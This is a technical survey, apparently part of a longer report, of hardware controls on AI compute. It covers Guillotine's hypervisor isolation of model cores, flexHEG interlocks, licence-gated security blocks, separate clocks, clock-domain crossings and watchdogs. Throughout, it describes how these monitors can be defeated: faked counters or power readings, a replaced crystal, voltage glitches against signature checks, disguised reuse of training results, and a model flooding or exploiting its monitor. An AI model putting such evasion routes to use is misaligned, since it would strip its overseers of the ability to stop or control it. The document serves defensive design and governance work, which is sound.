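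Control buses run in one direction, from the hypervisor cores to the model cores. A hypervisor core can use them to pause a model core, read or change its registers, run it one instruction at a time, wipe its caches and other internal state, and resume it or cut its power. Another private bus lets the hypervisor core read and write the memory of a halted model core. The model cores can't reach any of these buses and have no instructions for accessing the hypervisor cores. Even a model with complete control of its own core can't block a pause or alter what the hypervisor core reads.

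A hypervisor core can also set watchpoints, which trigger when the model accesses chosen code or data. It can lock a model core's memory settings so that the model can't add executable code or overwrite existing code. Mickens and colleagues include this lock to stop a model from rewriting itself.

The model core can't use a network card or disk directly. It writes its request into memory it shares with a hypervisor core, then sends that core an interrupt. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, operates the device and writes the result back into the shared memory. All of the model's inputs and outputs therefore pass through software that can log, change or refuse them.

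These requests give the model some influence over its monitor. The model could send so many interrupts that the hypervisor core has no time for anything else, so the hardware limits how fast they arrive. A malformed request might also exploit a bug in the code that examines it. Mickens and colleagues want developers to prove mathematically that this code is correct, and they expect this to be possible because the hypervisor does less than an ordinary one. For example, it doesn't schedule several guests on one core.

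When something looks wrong, the system can apply one of six levels of isolation. At the standard level the model can use all the devices it has permission for, and on probation it faces restrictions or extra logging. At the third level it loses all outside contact, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them. The fourth level switches off every core and disconnects the cables, the fifth damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the machine. The hypervisor can only move to a stricter level. Three of the seven human administrators can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it requires five. The system also goes offline if the hypervisor cores and the administrators' console stop exchanging regular signals.

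Guillotine is a position paper that reports no prototype or measurements, so it is unclear how much the design would slow a model down. The monitor must halt a model core to read its memory, so the slowdown would depend on how often it does this. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector that decides whether a model is misbehaving as a black box. Guillotine supplies the detector with observations and carries out its decisions.

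The largest gap in the design is its handling of GPUs. Mickens and colleagues note that GPUs typically do most of the work when a model runs, but the model cores in their design are CPU cores, and the model reaches the GPU through the hypervisor, like any other device. A hypervisor core can inspect what the model sends to the GPU and refuse to pass it on. But Mickens and colleagues don't explain how to halt a GPU partway through a program, read its registers or clear its caches. They also want the hypervisor to examine and change the model's internal values at each step. On a GPU server, most of those values and most of the weights are in the GPU's own memory, so locking the CPU core's memory settings doesn't protect them.

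A GPU would probably need its own control buses to close this gap. The nearest thing on current NVIDIA chips is the GPU System Processor, but the host's driver controls it. A hypervisor core can easily examine a text prompt, but software on a few CPU cores would be too slow to inspect all the data passing between GPUs, because an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over direct links.

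### Gating the data path

The flexHEG proposals place an interlock on the path that data and instructions must take to enter or leave the accelerator, so they don't depend on controls inside it. The guarantee processor reads the data as it passes through the interlock's buffer, checks it against a set of rules, and controls the encryption keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne, explains that the accelerator can then remain a black box. The same design could work with chips from several makers, who would have to reveal less about their chips.

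The path alone doesn't reveal everything, so the guarantee processor may use other measurements. Some of these would be easier for the chip's owner to falsify than others.

| Source | What it can reveal | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | Model architecture and the current state of the computation | A sophisticated owner might fake reads that pass through other components |
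| Instructions sent to the accelerator | The kind of computation | Useful only if the accelerator really executes what it receives |
| Network traffic | How accelerators share out a job | Strong if all of it has to pass through the interlock |
| Performance counters | Numbers of operations, memory accesses and transfers | Depends on the accelerator's own reports |
| Power use | The type of workload and unusual patterns | Hard to fake without changing the hardware, but gives little detail |

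An existing flexHEG prototype measures power at high resolution. Combining several sources of measurements makes cheating harder, because the owner has to keep all the false readings consistent. For example, an owner who makes the counters show a light workload also has to hide that the chip is drawing full power.

The guarantee processor can prevent unapproved devices from reading its accelerator's data by withholding the key. Before a group of accelerators starts a job, each guarantee processor receives a list of the devices its accelerator will send data to. It creates a key for the outgoing data, encrypts the key, and sends it only to the approved devices. The processors can also be set to require permission from an outside authority first, which would let a regulator limit how many chips work together.

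Encryption at these speeds takes substantial computing. Petrie and Aarne estimate roughly 75 operations per byte. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's direct links, at 900 gigabytes a second, would take computing equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity. Encrypting all its memory traffic, at about 3 terabytes a second, would take about 11%. Encrypting the slower PCIe connection to the rest of the server, at 128 gigabytes a second, would take about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits might reduce this overhead, but an interlock closer to the accelerator's cores has to handle more traffic.

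To enforce a limit on the computation used to train a model, the guarantee processors have to add up work across many chips. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each interlock keeps a list of all the accelerators whose work could have influenced its data, with a count of operations for each. It sends this list along with any outgoing data. The receiving interlock merges the list into its own, keeping the higher count for any accelerator that appears on both.

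Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes, far less than the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange. If the number of operations performed while a result is being sent exceeds an allowance declared at the start, the interlock stops the transfer.

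The owner can still attack the inputs to this calculation. Each local count must come from performance counters, instructions or power readings, which have the weaknesses listed above. The owner could also restart the count by saving the results of one large job and feeding them into the next, disguised as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors could certify large sets of outside data, or that the interlock could accept only data that existed months earlier. The age requirement would force an owner to wait months between large jobs that build on each other.

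A more ambitious approach checks the computation itself. The developer declares each operation, such as multiplying two particular blocks of numbers, and the guarantee processor recalculates a random part of the result. The developer can declare some programs in full before they start, but has to declare the operations of others as they happen, including models that choose which parts of the network to use for each piece of text.

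Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one streaming multiprocessor, one of the repeated units that make up a GPU. They put the number of these units on NVIDIA's Blackwell chip at 192, so the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the chip's computing power, or 0.5%. If it rechecks each operation with probability p, the chance that it catches at least one of k falsely declared operations is

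1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1/192, the chance of detection is 0.5% for a single false operation, 41% for a hundred and 99.5% for a thousand. This assumes that the processor chooses operations independently and that the owner can't predict its choices. Random rechecking is therefore well suited to exposing a large hidden training run, which would involve far more than a thousand false operations, but poorly suited to catching one small deviation.

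Rechecking also fails if the guarantee processor works from false data. A compromised accelerator could return the declared values whenever the processor reads its memory and run a different computation between reads. Petrie and Aarne leave open how hard it would be to sustain this deception if the interlock still received the true network traffic. They also warn that badly timed checks could create weaknesses and that strict timing rules could slow down honest developers.

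An interlock on the accelerator's outer connections also can't immediately stop work on data already inside, but it can block more data from entering and the results from leaving. That may be enough to enforce a limit on training, since the trained model can't leave. It is less useful if the accelerator is already steering a machine through another connection, so the interlock has to cover every outgoing connection.

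### Distributing the lock

Simplex, Guillotine and flexHEG each give one monitor authority over the model, so an attacker may need to defeat only that monitor. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, makes a similar objection to locks that rely on a chip's firmware, including one Petrie proposed earlier. For example, an attacker may be able to make a false signature pass by disturbing the supply voltage just as the chip checks it. The same objection applies to a governor core that holds the only switch.

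Petrie's alternative has no central governor. It places thousands of small security blocks throughout the accelerator, and each one performs a simple task that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or sending packets of data left or right. A block does its task only while it has a usage allowance, which follows four rules:

1. The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on.
2. A valid licence increases it by a set amount.
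3. Each operation that the block permits reduces it by one.
4. At zero, the block stops performing its task.

To get a licence, the block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. That authority signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. Because each request uses a new 128-bit number, an old licence is useless. Even if a million chips with 10,000 blocks each used two licences per block every day for five years, the chance of a new number matching any of the roughly 36 trillion old ones would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

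The chip stops unless it keeps receiving permission, because an authority can't reliably send a stop command to a stolen chip in a shielded building. But this makes stopping slow, since a chip keeps working until its current licence runs out, even if the authority has decided to stop it. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users. Shorter licences would stop a chip sooner but make such shutdowns more likely.

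The blocks take up very little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors per gate, Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000 transistors. The overhead for 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, is then

40,000 × 10,000 / 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

or 0.5%. This is a share of the transistors, and the share of the area could differ. The calculation also leaves out the wiring that carries requests and licences to and from the blocks. Petrie acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

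The security comes from forcing an attacker to bypass many blocks while keeping them working. Suppose an attacker has a 99.9% chance of bypassing any one block and must bypass all 10,000. If the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding on the whole chip is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie also wants to put each block's security circuits right next to its working circuits, so that an attacker who tries to cut one with an ion beam risks destroying the other.

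However, the blocks are not independent if they share a design flaw. A method for forging signatures would open all of them at once, as would theft of the authority's secret key. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several types of block on one chip. Some would use different forms of cryptography, and others would use no cryptography but compare parts of a large secret stored in the block. Splitting control of the signing key among several parties would reduce the risk of theft. An attacker might also look for a way to run programs using only circuits that no block controls, so designers would have to check that every useful path through the chip crosses several blocks.

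Having so many blocks also makes accidental shutdowns more likely. If each block had a one in a million chance of locking by mistake, and one locked block could spoil the chip's results, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail. Petrie expects the usual methods for testing chip components to keep this risk down. Sending out the random numbers may also worry owners who keep their chips disconnected from outside networks. Petrie estimates that this data comes to about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 numbers of 128 bits take up 160 kilobytes.

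These blocks hardly observe the computation. They count operations and check licences, but they can't distinguish medical research from an attack on a bank. The authority has to use other information to decide whether to issue the next licence. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular models or approved workloads, but the blocks would then have to recognise those models or workloads, which requires far more than counting operations.

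### What a small monitor can check

The safety islands on today's car chips have a few small cores and a few megabytes of memory. A monitor of this size can apply a simple rule to everything, as the Simplex monitor does, or a thorough check to a small sample. It can't thoroughly recheck everything a large model does, because that would take about as much computing as running the model.

Even rechecking 1/192 of the work is too much for such an island. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 performs 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1/192 of that is about 10 trillion. That is more than the entire deep-learning accelerator on TI's TDA4VM can perform. Blackwell chips are faster than the H100, so rechecking the same share of their work would require even more operations a second. A guarantee processor that worked at this rate would need its own accelerator, which would make it harder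 to keep the processor simple enough to audit. Petrie and Aarne say a slower one could still work, but it would recheck a smaller sample and miss more.

The monitor also needs access to the data. If it reads an H100's memory over the PCIe connection, it can copy at most about 4% of what the chip reads and writes, even if nothing else uses that connection. Petrie and Aarne consider having a language model review logs of instructions and usage for signs of a disguised workload, which would be much more flexible than applying a fixed rule. But if the model runs on the accelerator it supervises, the monitor again depends on that accelerator. Running the model on separate secure hardware would require adding that hardware.

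Making a monitor more independent doesn't make it better at recognising harm. Suppose a monitor recognises 60% of harmful computations when it is running, and always stops the ones it recognises. If its designers raise the chance that it is running from 99.9% to 99.9999%, the share of harmful computations it stops rises from 59.94% to just under 60%. To stop more than 60%, they have to improve its detection.

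Even a monitor that could observe everything on the chip would miss some harms. Petrie and colleagues give the example of someone using AI chips to search a computer system for security flaws. The computation can be identical whether that person plans to fix the flaws or exploit them.

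## Separate clocks

A monitor acts only when its clock ticks. If the clock stops, the monitor stops too and raises no alarm. If the clock slows down, every time limit the monitor enforces gets longer. Many chips therefore give the monitor its own clock domain, but separate domains can still share a source. On some safety chips, the monitor and the inference compute both depend on one crystal.

### From the crystal to the circuit

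A chip's clock signal usually comes from a quartz crystal on the circuit board. The crystal vibrates at a steady frequency, typically accurate to within tens of parts per million, and a circuit on the chip keeps it vibrating and turns the vibration into an electrical signal. A chip can also have an internal RC oscillator, whose frequency depends on how fast a capacitor charges through a resistor. An RC oscillator needs no parts outside the chip but is much less accurate than a crystal.

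The phase-locked loop (PLL) that multiplies this frequency has its own adjustable oscillator. It divides the oscillator's output by a set number, compares the result with the crystal's signal, and adjusts the oscillator until the two match. With a 25 MHz crystal and a divisor of 8, the output settles at 200 MHz. After the PLL, a divider can lower the frequency for slower circuits, and a clock gate can stop the signal to idle circuits. A distribution tree of wires and amplifiers then carries the signal to the flip-flops, which each store one bit and update it at a tick.

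Two clock domains can share any of these stages.

| Last stage the two clocks share | What the monitor's clock survives | What still disturbs both clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Divider | Someone gates off the accelerator's clock | A wrong divider setting, a PLL fault, a crystal fault |
| PLL | Someone slows the accelerator through its own divider | A PLL fault, a crystal fault |
| Crystal | The accelerator's PLL fails or gets a wrong setting | A crystal that stops or drifts |
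| None | The accelerator's crystal fails | Heat, or a voltage dip that reaches both sides |

*Metastability and Synchronizers* (Ginosar, 2011) describes clock domains that run from the same clock and differ only in when each tick arrives. Engineers have to treat these domains as separate when passing signals between them, but a fault in the shared clock stops all of them.

Texas Instruments (TI) Jacinto 7 chips normally belong in the third row of the table, although their safety island has its own clock domain. On one of these chips, the DRA821, the island's PLLs take their reference from a crystal oscillator, HFOSC0. The main domain's PLLs use the same oscillator by default and switch to a second one, HFOSC1, only if software selects it. According to TI, HFOSC1 provides audio frequencies, so a customer might well leave it out.

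Texas Instruments' *TDA4VM/TDA4VH/TDA4VL*, an answer on the company's support forum, confirms that the second crystal is optional and that some customers use one and others two. With one crystal, the island can still run through a fault in the main domain, and adding the second lets it also run through a failure of the main domain's crystal. But the island always relies on HFOSC0, and TI warns that the whole chip loses its functions if HFOSC0 is lost. Each of Carfield's three clock domains has its own PLL, but the PLLs could still share a reference clock. NVIDIA, by contrast, gives Orin's island a dedicated crystal.

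### What a separate clock gives the monitor

A monitor with its own clock keeps running when the accelerator's clock stops, speeds up or slows down. Even in normal operation, power management changes the accelerator's frequency with the load, so if the monitor shared this clock, 1,000 ticks would last a different length of time from one moment to the next. The monitor would also slow itself down whenever it throttled the accelerator, just when it needed to check that the throttling had worked.

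A separate clock also lets the monitor measure the accelerator's clock. This can reveal a fault or an attempt to run the chip outside its permitted settings, but not what the accelerator is computing.

A monitor with its own clock can still read incorrect data. If the accelerator hangs after writing a sensor reading to a shared register, the monitor can keep reading that old value every millisecond, on schedule. A separate clock also doesn't give the monitor priority in shared memory. And if the monitor shares the accelerator's power supply, a failure of that supply can stop the monitor's clock.

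### Measuring one clock against another

A dual-clock comparator checks a clock by counting that clock's cycles during a fixed number of cycles of a reference clock. Suppose the reference runs at 10 MHz and the accelerator's clock should run at 200 MHz. During 1,000 reference cycles, which take 100 microseconds, the comparator should count 20,000 cycles of the accelerator's clock. The count rises to 20,200 if that clock is 1% fast and falls to 19,800 if it is 1% slow. Texas Instruments (2018) suggests a similar arrangement for one of its microcontrollers, with a 10 MHz reference checking a clock from a phase-locked loop (PLL).

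TI's circuit does the same job with three countdown counters (Texas Instruments, 2023). One counts cycles of the reference clock, and another counts cycles of the clock under test. When the reference counter reaches zero, the third counter starts and defines a short window. The clock under test passes if its counter reaches zero within that window.

The window has to be wider than the permitted error because the counting is inexact. Texas Instruments (2022) allows 8 reference cycles for this, plus a further amount because the two clocks aren't aligned. Without that further amount, a 1% tolerance over 1,000 cycles requires a margin of 10 + 8 = 18 cycles on each side. The comparator accepts a clock that finishes between cycles 982 and 1,018, so a clock that is 1.5% slow may pass, because it finishes at about cycle 1,015.

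Counting for longer reduces this problem. Over 10,000 cycles the margin is 108, or 1.08%, but the check takes a millisecond. The counter for the clock under test can hold at most 1,048,575, so at this ratio a measurement can last about 52,000 reference cycles at most, and the tolerance can be no tighter than about 0.015%. A designer therefore has to choose between a short measurement, which detects large errors quickly, and a longer one, which can also detect small errors.

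If both clocks come from one crystal, the comparison can't detect a change in that crystal's frequency. If the crystal slows by 1%, the reference falls to 9.9 MHz and the accelerator's clock to 198 MHz, but the ratio is still 20, so the comparator counts 20,000 and reports no error. The monitor's timers also run 1% slow, so a limit of 100 milliseconds becomes 101.

An internal RC oscillator avoids this shared cause, but it may be too inaccurate to detect small errors. Texas Instruments' *am2634 deviation of internal oscillator* gives the accuracy of the 10 MHz RC oscillator on the AM2634, a TI microcontroller, as ±20%. Over 1,000 cycles of this oscillator, a perfect 200 MHz clock could produce any count from about 16,700 to 25,000. The comparator has to accept every count in that range, so it could miss a clock that is 15% fast. The same chip's slower RC oscillator is nominally 32 kHz but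 can run at anything from 16 to 60 kHz.

Some RC oscillators are more accurate. Microchip's *Internal Oscillators* gives ±1.8% at 25°C and 3 volts for the main internal oscillator of the AVR SD, a small microcontroller for safety functions. That would narrow the range to about 19,650 to 20,370. A second crystal is far more accurate than an RC oscillator and still independent of the first crystal, but it needs an extra part and two pins. Even with two good clocks, a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong, so the monitor needs a third clock to identify it or has to treat every mismatch as a fault.

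These details matter more when the chip's owner is the adversary, because the crystal is on the owner's board. Suppose governance logic limits the number of operations per day, and the owner replaces the crystal with a signal generator set 10% fast. The monitor's day then ends after 21.8 hours, and the owner gets about 10% more operations than the rule allows. An on-die RC oscillator accurate to ±20% would expose a doubled clock but wouldn't reliably expose a 10% change. The owner may also be able to shift the RC oscillator by changing the chip's voltage or temperature, since Texas Instruments notes that the slow clock derived from the DRA821's RC oscillator varies with both.

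Software can defeat the check without any change to the board. It selects the reference, the clock under test and the expected ratio (Texas Instruments, 2024). Anyone who can change these settings can choose two clocks with a common source, or enter the ratio that a tampered clock will produce. The AM64x has seven comparators, one in the safety domain and six in the main domain. The island should therefore use its own comparator for any check it relies on, and a firewall should block the main cores from accessing the settings.

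The reference clock can also stop, and Microchip's *CFM Operation* warns that the AVR SD's frequency monitor then never finishes its measurement, so no error appears. Microchip's remedy is a separate detector that monitors the reference. Microchip's *CFM Test* describes a self-test for the frequency monitor, in which software measures a clock against itself for 8 cycles and should get a count from 6 to 10. The software first sets limits that the count should satisfy, then limits that are too low, then limits that are too high, and checks that only the last two raise an error.

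### When a clock stops

Measuring a frequency takes time, so chips often have a simpler circuit that only checks whether a clock is still ticking. On TI's AM62x, this circuit uses a 12.5 MHz RC oscillator and declares the crystal's clock lost when it hasn't changed for 9 of the oscillator's periods, or 0.72 microseconds (Texas Instruments, 2023). On TI's C2000 controllers, detection can take up to 8,192 cycles of the internal oscillator, or about 0.8 milliseconds at 10 MHz. The AVR SD checks for ticks during 8 cycles of a reference clock and uses 2 more to report the result and start again, according to Microchip's *CFD Operation*.

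This kind of detector can miss a clock that has slowed without stopping. If the AVR SD's clock and reference normally run at the same speed, the clock could fall to a quarter of its frequency and still tick about twice in each 8-cycle check. A monitor that depends on deadlines therefore also needs a frequency measurement.

On TI's AM243x, the detector is on from reset and software can't disable it, according to Texas Instruments' *am2434 on chip oscillator clock detection ococlkdet no info in trm*. But software has to enable the automatic switch to the RC oscillator and configure the error signal that reports the failure to the rest of the system. The switch is also off by default on the DRA821, so the island's PLLs stay connected to the crystal after it fails.

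If the switch is on when the crystal stops, the PLLs lose lock and the chip runs directly from the 12.5 MHz oscillator until they lock again at a new frequency. Texas Instruments calls the loss of this crystal a "catastrophic failure" that requires help from outside the chip. The chip pulls an error pin low, and an external power controller can then try turning everything off and on again. A brief clock disturbance might instead hang the chip, in which case a watchdog resets it.

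In *AM6422*, a thread on TI's support forum, an engineer named Pratibha describes testing this on an AM64x evaluation board by turning off the chip's external 25 MHz clock. The chip detected the loss, pulled its error pin low and continued on a 12.5 MHz clock. It stayed on the slower clock when the 25 MHz clock returned, even after a warm reset. When Pratibha turned the power off and on with the external clock missing, the chip didn't start.

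TI's staff replied that this is how the chip should behave. They said that the RC oscillator is only meant to keep the error-reporting circuit running, that the chip isn't expected to operate fully on it, and that some serial links may fail because the clock is too inaccurate. The fallback may therefore give the monitor enough time to save a log and signal an external chip, but it isn't suitable for continuing to supervise an accelerator. Software also has to allow for the slower clock. If a PLL keeps the same multiplier while its reference drops from 25 to 12.5 MHz, its output frequency halves, and a timeout that counts cycles takes twice as long.

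The AVR SD's response to a main clock failure depends on the clock's source. If the source was external, the chip switches to its internal oscillator and sends an interrupt. If it was internal, the chip requests a reset, since everything that ran on that clock has stopped. Microchip's *Fail-Safe Clock Monitor (FSCM)* describes another of the company's designs, which falls back to an untuned 8 MHz oscillator. That clock monitor halts when the chip goes to sleep, so a designer has to decide whether a sleeping chip needs supervision.

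A fallback oscillator can become a single point of failure. On the DRA821, one RC oscillator serves the loss detector, the comparators, some timers and parts of the reset logic. If it fails, several protections listed as separate features may fail together.

### Passing signals between clocks

Separate clocks make communication harder because a signal from one domain can change at any moment relative to the other domain's ticks. A flip-flop needs its input to stay constant briefly before and after each tick. If the input changes during that period, the flip-flop may capture a voltage halfway between 0 and 1. Electronic Design's *Clock Domain Crossing and Synchronizers (Part 1)* explains that the input gate closes before the circuit inside has finished changing. The flip-flop is then metastable, which means it will eventually settle at 0 or 1, but nobody can predict which, or exactly when.

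This happens often. Ginosar takes a receiving clock of 1 GHz, a signal that changes 100 million times a second, and a sensitive period of 20 picoseconds around each tick. Multiplying the three gives 2 million metastable events a second. They do no harm if they end before another circuit uses the value, and the chance that one lasts longer than a time t falls exponentially with t. The mean time between failures is therefore

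MTBF = exp(t/τ) / (Tw × fc × fd)

where t is the time allowed for settling, τ is a property of the flip-flop, Tw is the sensitive period, fc is the frequency of the receiving clock, and fd is how often the signal changes.

Designers normally provide the settling time by placing two flip-flops in a row, both on the receiver's clock. The second samples the first's output one tick later, which at 1 GHz allows up to 1 nanosecond for settling. If τ and Tw are both 20 picoseconds, the full nanosecond gives exp(50) divided by 2 million, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ seconds (82 million years) between failures. If long wires between the flip-flops use up 0.6 nanoseconds, the remaining 0.4 gives exp(20) divided by 2 million, or about 243 seconds, so the circuit fails roughly every four minutes. Ginosar notes that placing the two flip-flops too far apart has caused quite a few unexpected failures.

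If a single crossing fails once in 82 million years, a chip with 1,000 such crossings would fail about once in 82,000 years, and a fleet of a million such chips would have a failure about once a month. The usual estimates for τ are lower. With a τ of 10 picoseconds, Ginosar gets 4 × 10²⁹ years for a single crossing. But τ can rise by several orders of magnitude at a low supply voltage or an extreme temperature. In one of his examples, τ is 100 picoseconds, Tw is 200 picoseconds, and the signal changes only 1,000 times a second. The two-flip-flop circuit then fails in less than two minutes. A third flip-flop raises the time to failure to about a month, and a fourth to more than 1,000 years.

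The voltage and temperature effects are a problem for a monitor because one of its jobs is to detect when the accelerator overheats or lowers the supply voltage. Designers should therefore calculate the settling time for the worst conditions in which the monitor has to work. They should also use the receiver's highest possible clock frequency, since a faster clock allows less time for settling.

A synchroniser outputs a clean 0 or 1, but a change in its input may take either one tick or two to appear. This rarely matters for a single wire, but it can cause serious errors in a group of wires, because some bits may arrive a tick before the others. Suppose the accelerator's operation counter goes from 7 to 8, which in binary is from 0111 to 1000. All four bits change, so a monitor that synchronised each bit separately could read 1111, or 15, and wrongly flag the accelerator for exceeding a limit.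 It could also read 0000 and record that the accelerator had done nothing.

To avoid this, the sender holds the data constant and sends a separate request signal, and only the request passes through a synchroniser. When the request reaches the receiver, the receiver stores the data and sends back an acknowledgement, which passes through a synchroniser on the sender's side. The acknowledgement also prevents the receiver from missing short signals. An accelerator running at 1 GHz could raise an error signal for one nanosecond, but a monitor running at 100 MHz samples its input only every 10 nanoseconds, so the accelerator has to hold the signal until the monitor acknowledges it.

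This exchange takes about three cycles of each clock, or six if both signals have to return to zero before the next transfer. With a monitor at 400 MHz and an accelerator at 1 GHz, that is about 10 nanoseconds, or 21 with the return to zero. Neither delay matters to a monitor that makes a decision every few milliseconds. But an interlock that moved 64 bytes per 21-nanosecond exchange would carry about 3 gigabytes a second, while an H100's links to other GPUs can carry 900.

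For large amounts of data, designers use an asynchronous queue, a small memory that one side fills and the other empties, each on its own clock. Each side keeps a pointer to its place in the queue, and only the pointers cross between the clocks. The pointers use Gray code, a way of counting in which only one bit changes at each step, so a pointer that crosses during a change gives either the old position or the new one. The queue can accept and deliver data on every tick. The crossing adds one or two ticks of delay when the queue is empty, and a word that arrives behind others is also delayed until they have been read.

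Neither method works if the other side's clock has stopped. The acknowledgement never arrives, or the queue fills up and nothing empties it, so the monitor needs a time limit on every exchange, which TI's timeout gaskets provide. A stopped clock can also block a stop command if the accelerator needs that clock to receive it. An asynchronous reset wire can avoid this because it can take effect at once, even without a clock. Designers typically synchronise the end of the reset signal so that all the circuits restart cleanly.

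Clock monitors need these crossings too. Microchip's *Monitored Clock Failure* notes that the delay in detecting drift includes both the counting period and the time taken by the crossing circuits. The crossings are also hard to verify. Engineers can test a design by simulating it with an extra tick of delay randomly added at some synchronisers, but n synchronisers give at least 2ⁿ combinations. Ginosar describes a spacecraft whose power supply blew up in testing because two synchronisers had read the same signal differently, and says that these simulations wouldn't have caught the error.

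### Lockstep cores and their clock

Lockstep cores normally share a clock because of the one-tick uncertainty. If each had its own clock, an input could reach one core a tick earlier than the other. Their outputs would then differ even though both cores were working correctly, and the comparator would raise false alarms.

When both cores share a clock, the comparator can't detect most faults in it. If the clock runs 20% slow, both cores slow down equally and their results still match. If it stops, the cores stop, and so does a comparator that runs on it. The two-cycle delay between TI's cores can expose a single bad tick, but it doesn't help when every tick is late.

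These cases need an outside check, which should run from a different oscillator. Microchip's AVR SD combines both kinds of protection. Its two lockstep cores run at up to 20 MHz, and the *AVR32SD20/28/32 Preliminary Data Sheet* (Microchip, 2025) also lists two clock failure detectors, two frequency monitors and a watchdog with its own oscillator.

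## Watchdogs and response times

A watchdog is a timer that acts unless the part it supervises reports before a deadline. A monitor with its own clock can act as a watchdog for the software that runs the model, because it can measure elapsed time whatever the inference compute is doing. A second watchdog, often on a separate chip, can time the monitor.

### From simple timers to questions and answers

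A simple watchdog counts towards a time limit, and the program it supervises restarts the count by sending a signal. If a program with ten routines gets stuck after the fifth, it never sends the signal, and the watchdog resets the processor. But if the program skips five routines and sends the signal early, the watchdog restarts the count without detecting the fault.

A windowed watchdog also rejects reports that come too soon. For a program that repeats every 20 milliseconds, a designer might accept reports between 15 and 25 milliseconds after the last one. A report after 8 milliseconds suggests the program has skipped some of its work or its clock is running fast. Texas Instruments (2019) offers this mode in a power-management chip for cars. The chip divides each cycle into two windows and accepts a signal only in the second. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, from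 In Compliance Magazine, describes watchdogs that also distinguish a late report from a missing one, so the system can log a small delay and continue.

A program can run its routines in the wrong order and still finish on time. To catch this, each routine can add its own marker to a list, and the program reports to the watchdog only if the list is complete and in order. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* describes this check and the question-and-answer watchdog, which sends the processor a number from which it must calculate the right answer and return it within the window. In a chip from Texas Instruments (2020), each question needs four correct answer bytes, with the first three arriving in order in the first window and the fourth in the second.

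The industrial standard IEC 61508 limits how much diagnostic coverage a designer may claim for each diagnostic method. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the method detects. The standard's low, medium and high levels correspond to 60%, 90% and 99%.

| Watchdog | Catches | Misses | Maximum coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A program that hangs or reports too late | Early reports, skipped routines | Low |
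| Windowed | Reports that are too early or too late | Routines in the wrong order, wrong results | Medium |
| Windowed, with a check on the order of routines | Bad timing, skipped or reordered routines | Wrong results within a routine | High |
| Question-and-answer | Bad timing, a processor that can't do the set calculation | Wrong results in any other calculation | No separate entry |

Analog Devices notes that for designs the standard may not address, engineers can validate a watchdog's claimed coverage only by inserting faults and counting how many it catches.

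A timely report to a watchdog shows only that the code that sends it ran. If a developer puts that code in a timer interrupt, it can keep reporting while the main program is frozen. A monitor should therefore report only after completing a full check. Reports from the model's own software are even less informative, because a language model can write instructions for an attack while its software answers every watchdog question correctly.

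The answers also don't prove who sent them. One Analog Devices watchdog uses a published formula that cycles through 255 values, and Texas Instruments notes that the supervised processor can generate the questions itself. An attacker who takes over that processor can run the same code and keep sending correct answers.

### A separate time base

A watchdog that shares a clock with the program it times can't detect a change in that clock's speed. Table A.10 of IEC 61508-2, which lists program-sequence checks, therefore specifies a separate time base for both simple and windowed watchdogs.

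A watchdog can have a separate time base without being on a separate chip. Texas Instruments (2025) describes a microcontroller whose independent watchdog has its own power and clock source on the same die. If the program doesn't report in time, this watchdog resets the device as fully as switching its power off and on. But a fault that damages the whole die could still disable the watchdog.

Safety manuals often call for an external watchdog for this reason. In its July 2024 manual for the F280013x microcontrollers, Texas Instruments "highly recommends" adding one to the internal watchdogs because an external watchdog has a clock, reset and power separate from the chip's. A designer can claim high effectiveness only if the external watchdog checks both the timing and the order of the program, or uses another suitable method. The manual cites clause A.9.3 of IEC 61508-7:2010 for this requirement.

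NXP, another chip maker, has a similar rule for its S32K microcontrollers, known as safety measure SM_041. In a reply on NXP's support forum, Aarul explains that the chip may stop responding and be unable to put itself in a safe state, so something outside the chip has to detect the failure. Regular messages between the chip's main core and another device can replace a dedicated watchdog, provided that the other device acts when the messages stop.

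NVIDIA uses regular signals, called heartbeats, on its Thor car chip. NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps* describes an error pin that keeps switching between high and low. The switching shows that something is still driving the pin, whereas a constant voltage could also come from a dead chip or a short circuit. A microcontroller outside Thor checks the pin every millisecond and exchanges messages with Thor's safety island every 10 milliseconds. If the pin gets stuck or the island reports a critical failure, the microcontroller can start a switch to a backup.

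### The response budget

A monitor that detects every fault is still useless if it acts too late. In ISO 26262, the time limit is the fault-tolerant time interval, which *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) gives as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. IEC 61508 has a similar limit, the process safety time. To find out whether a monitor meets the limit, a designer can add up four parts of its response:

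response time = observation interval + evaluation + signalling + action

The observation interval counts in full because a fault may occur just after the monitor takes a reading. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) uses a coarser division into detection and reaction. The first two parts of the sum make up detection, and the last two make up reaction.

In this example, a monitor reads the accelerator's state every 20 milliseconds. It takes 5 milliseconds to evaluate a reading and 1 to send a stop signal, and the accelerator takes 4 to stop. The total is 30 milliseconds, well within a fault-tolerant time interval of 100. The table shows what happens if evaluation takes eight times as long, perhaps because the monitor is waiting for shared memory, and what happens if a read never finishes.

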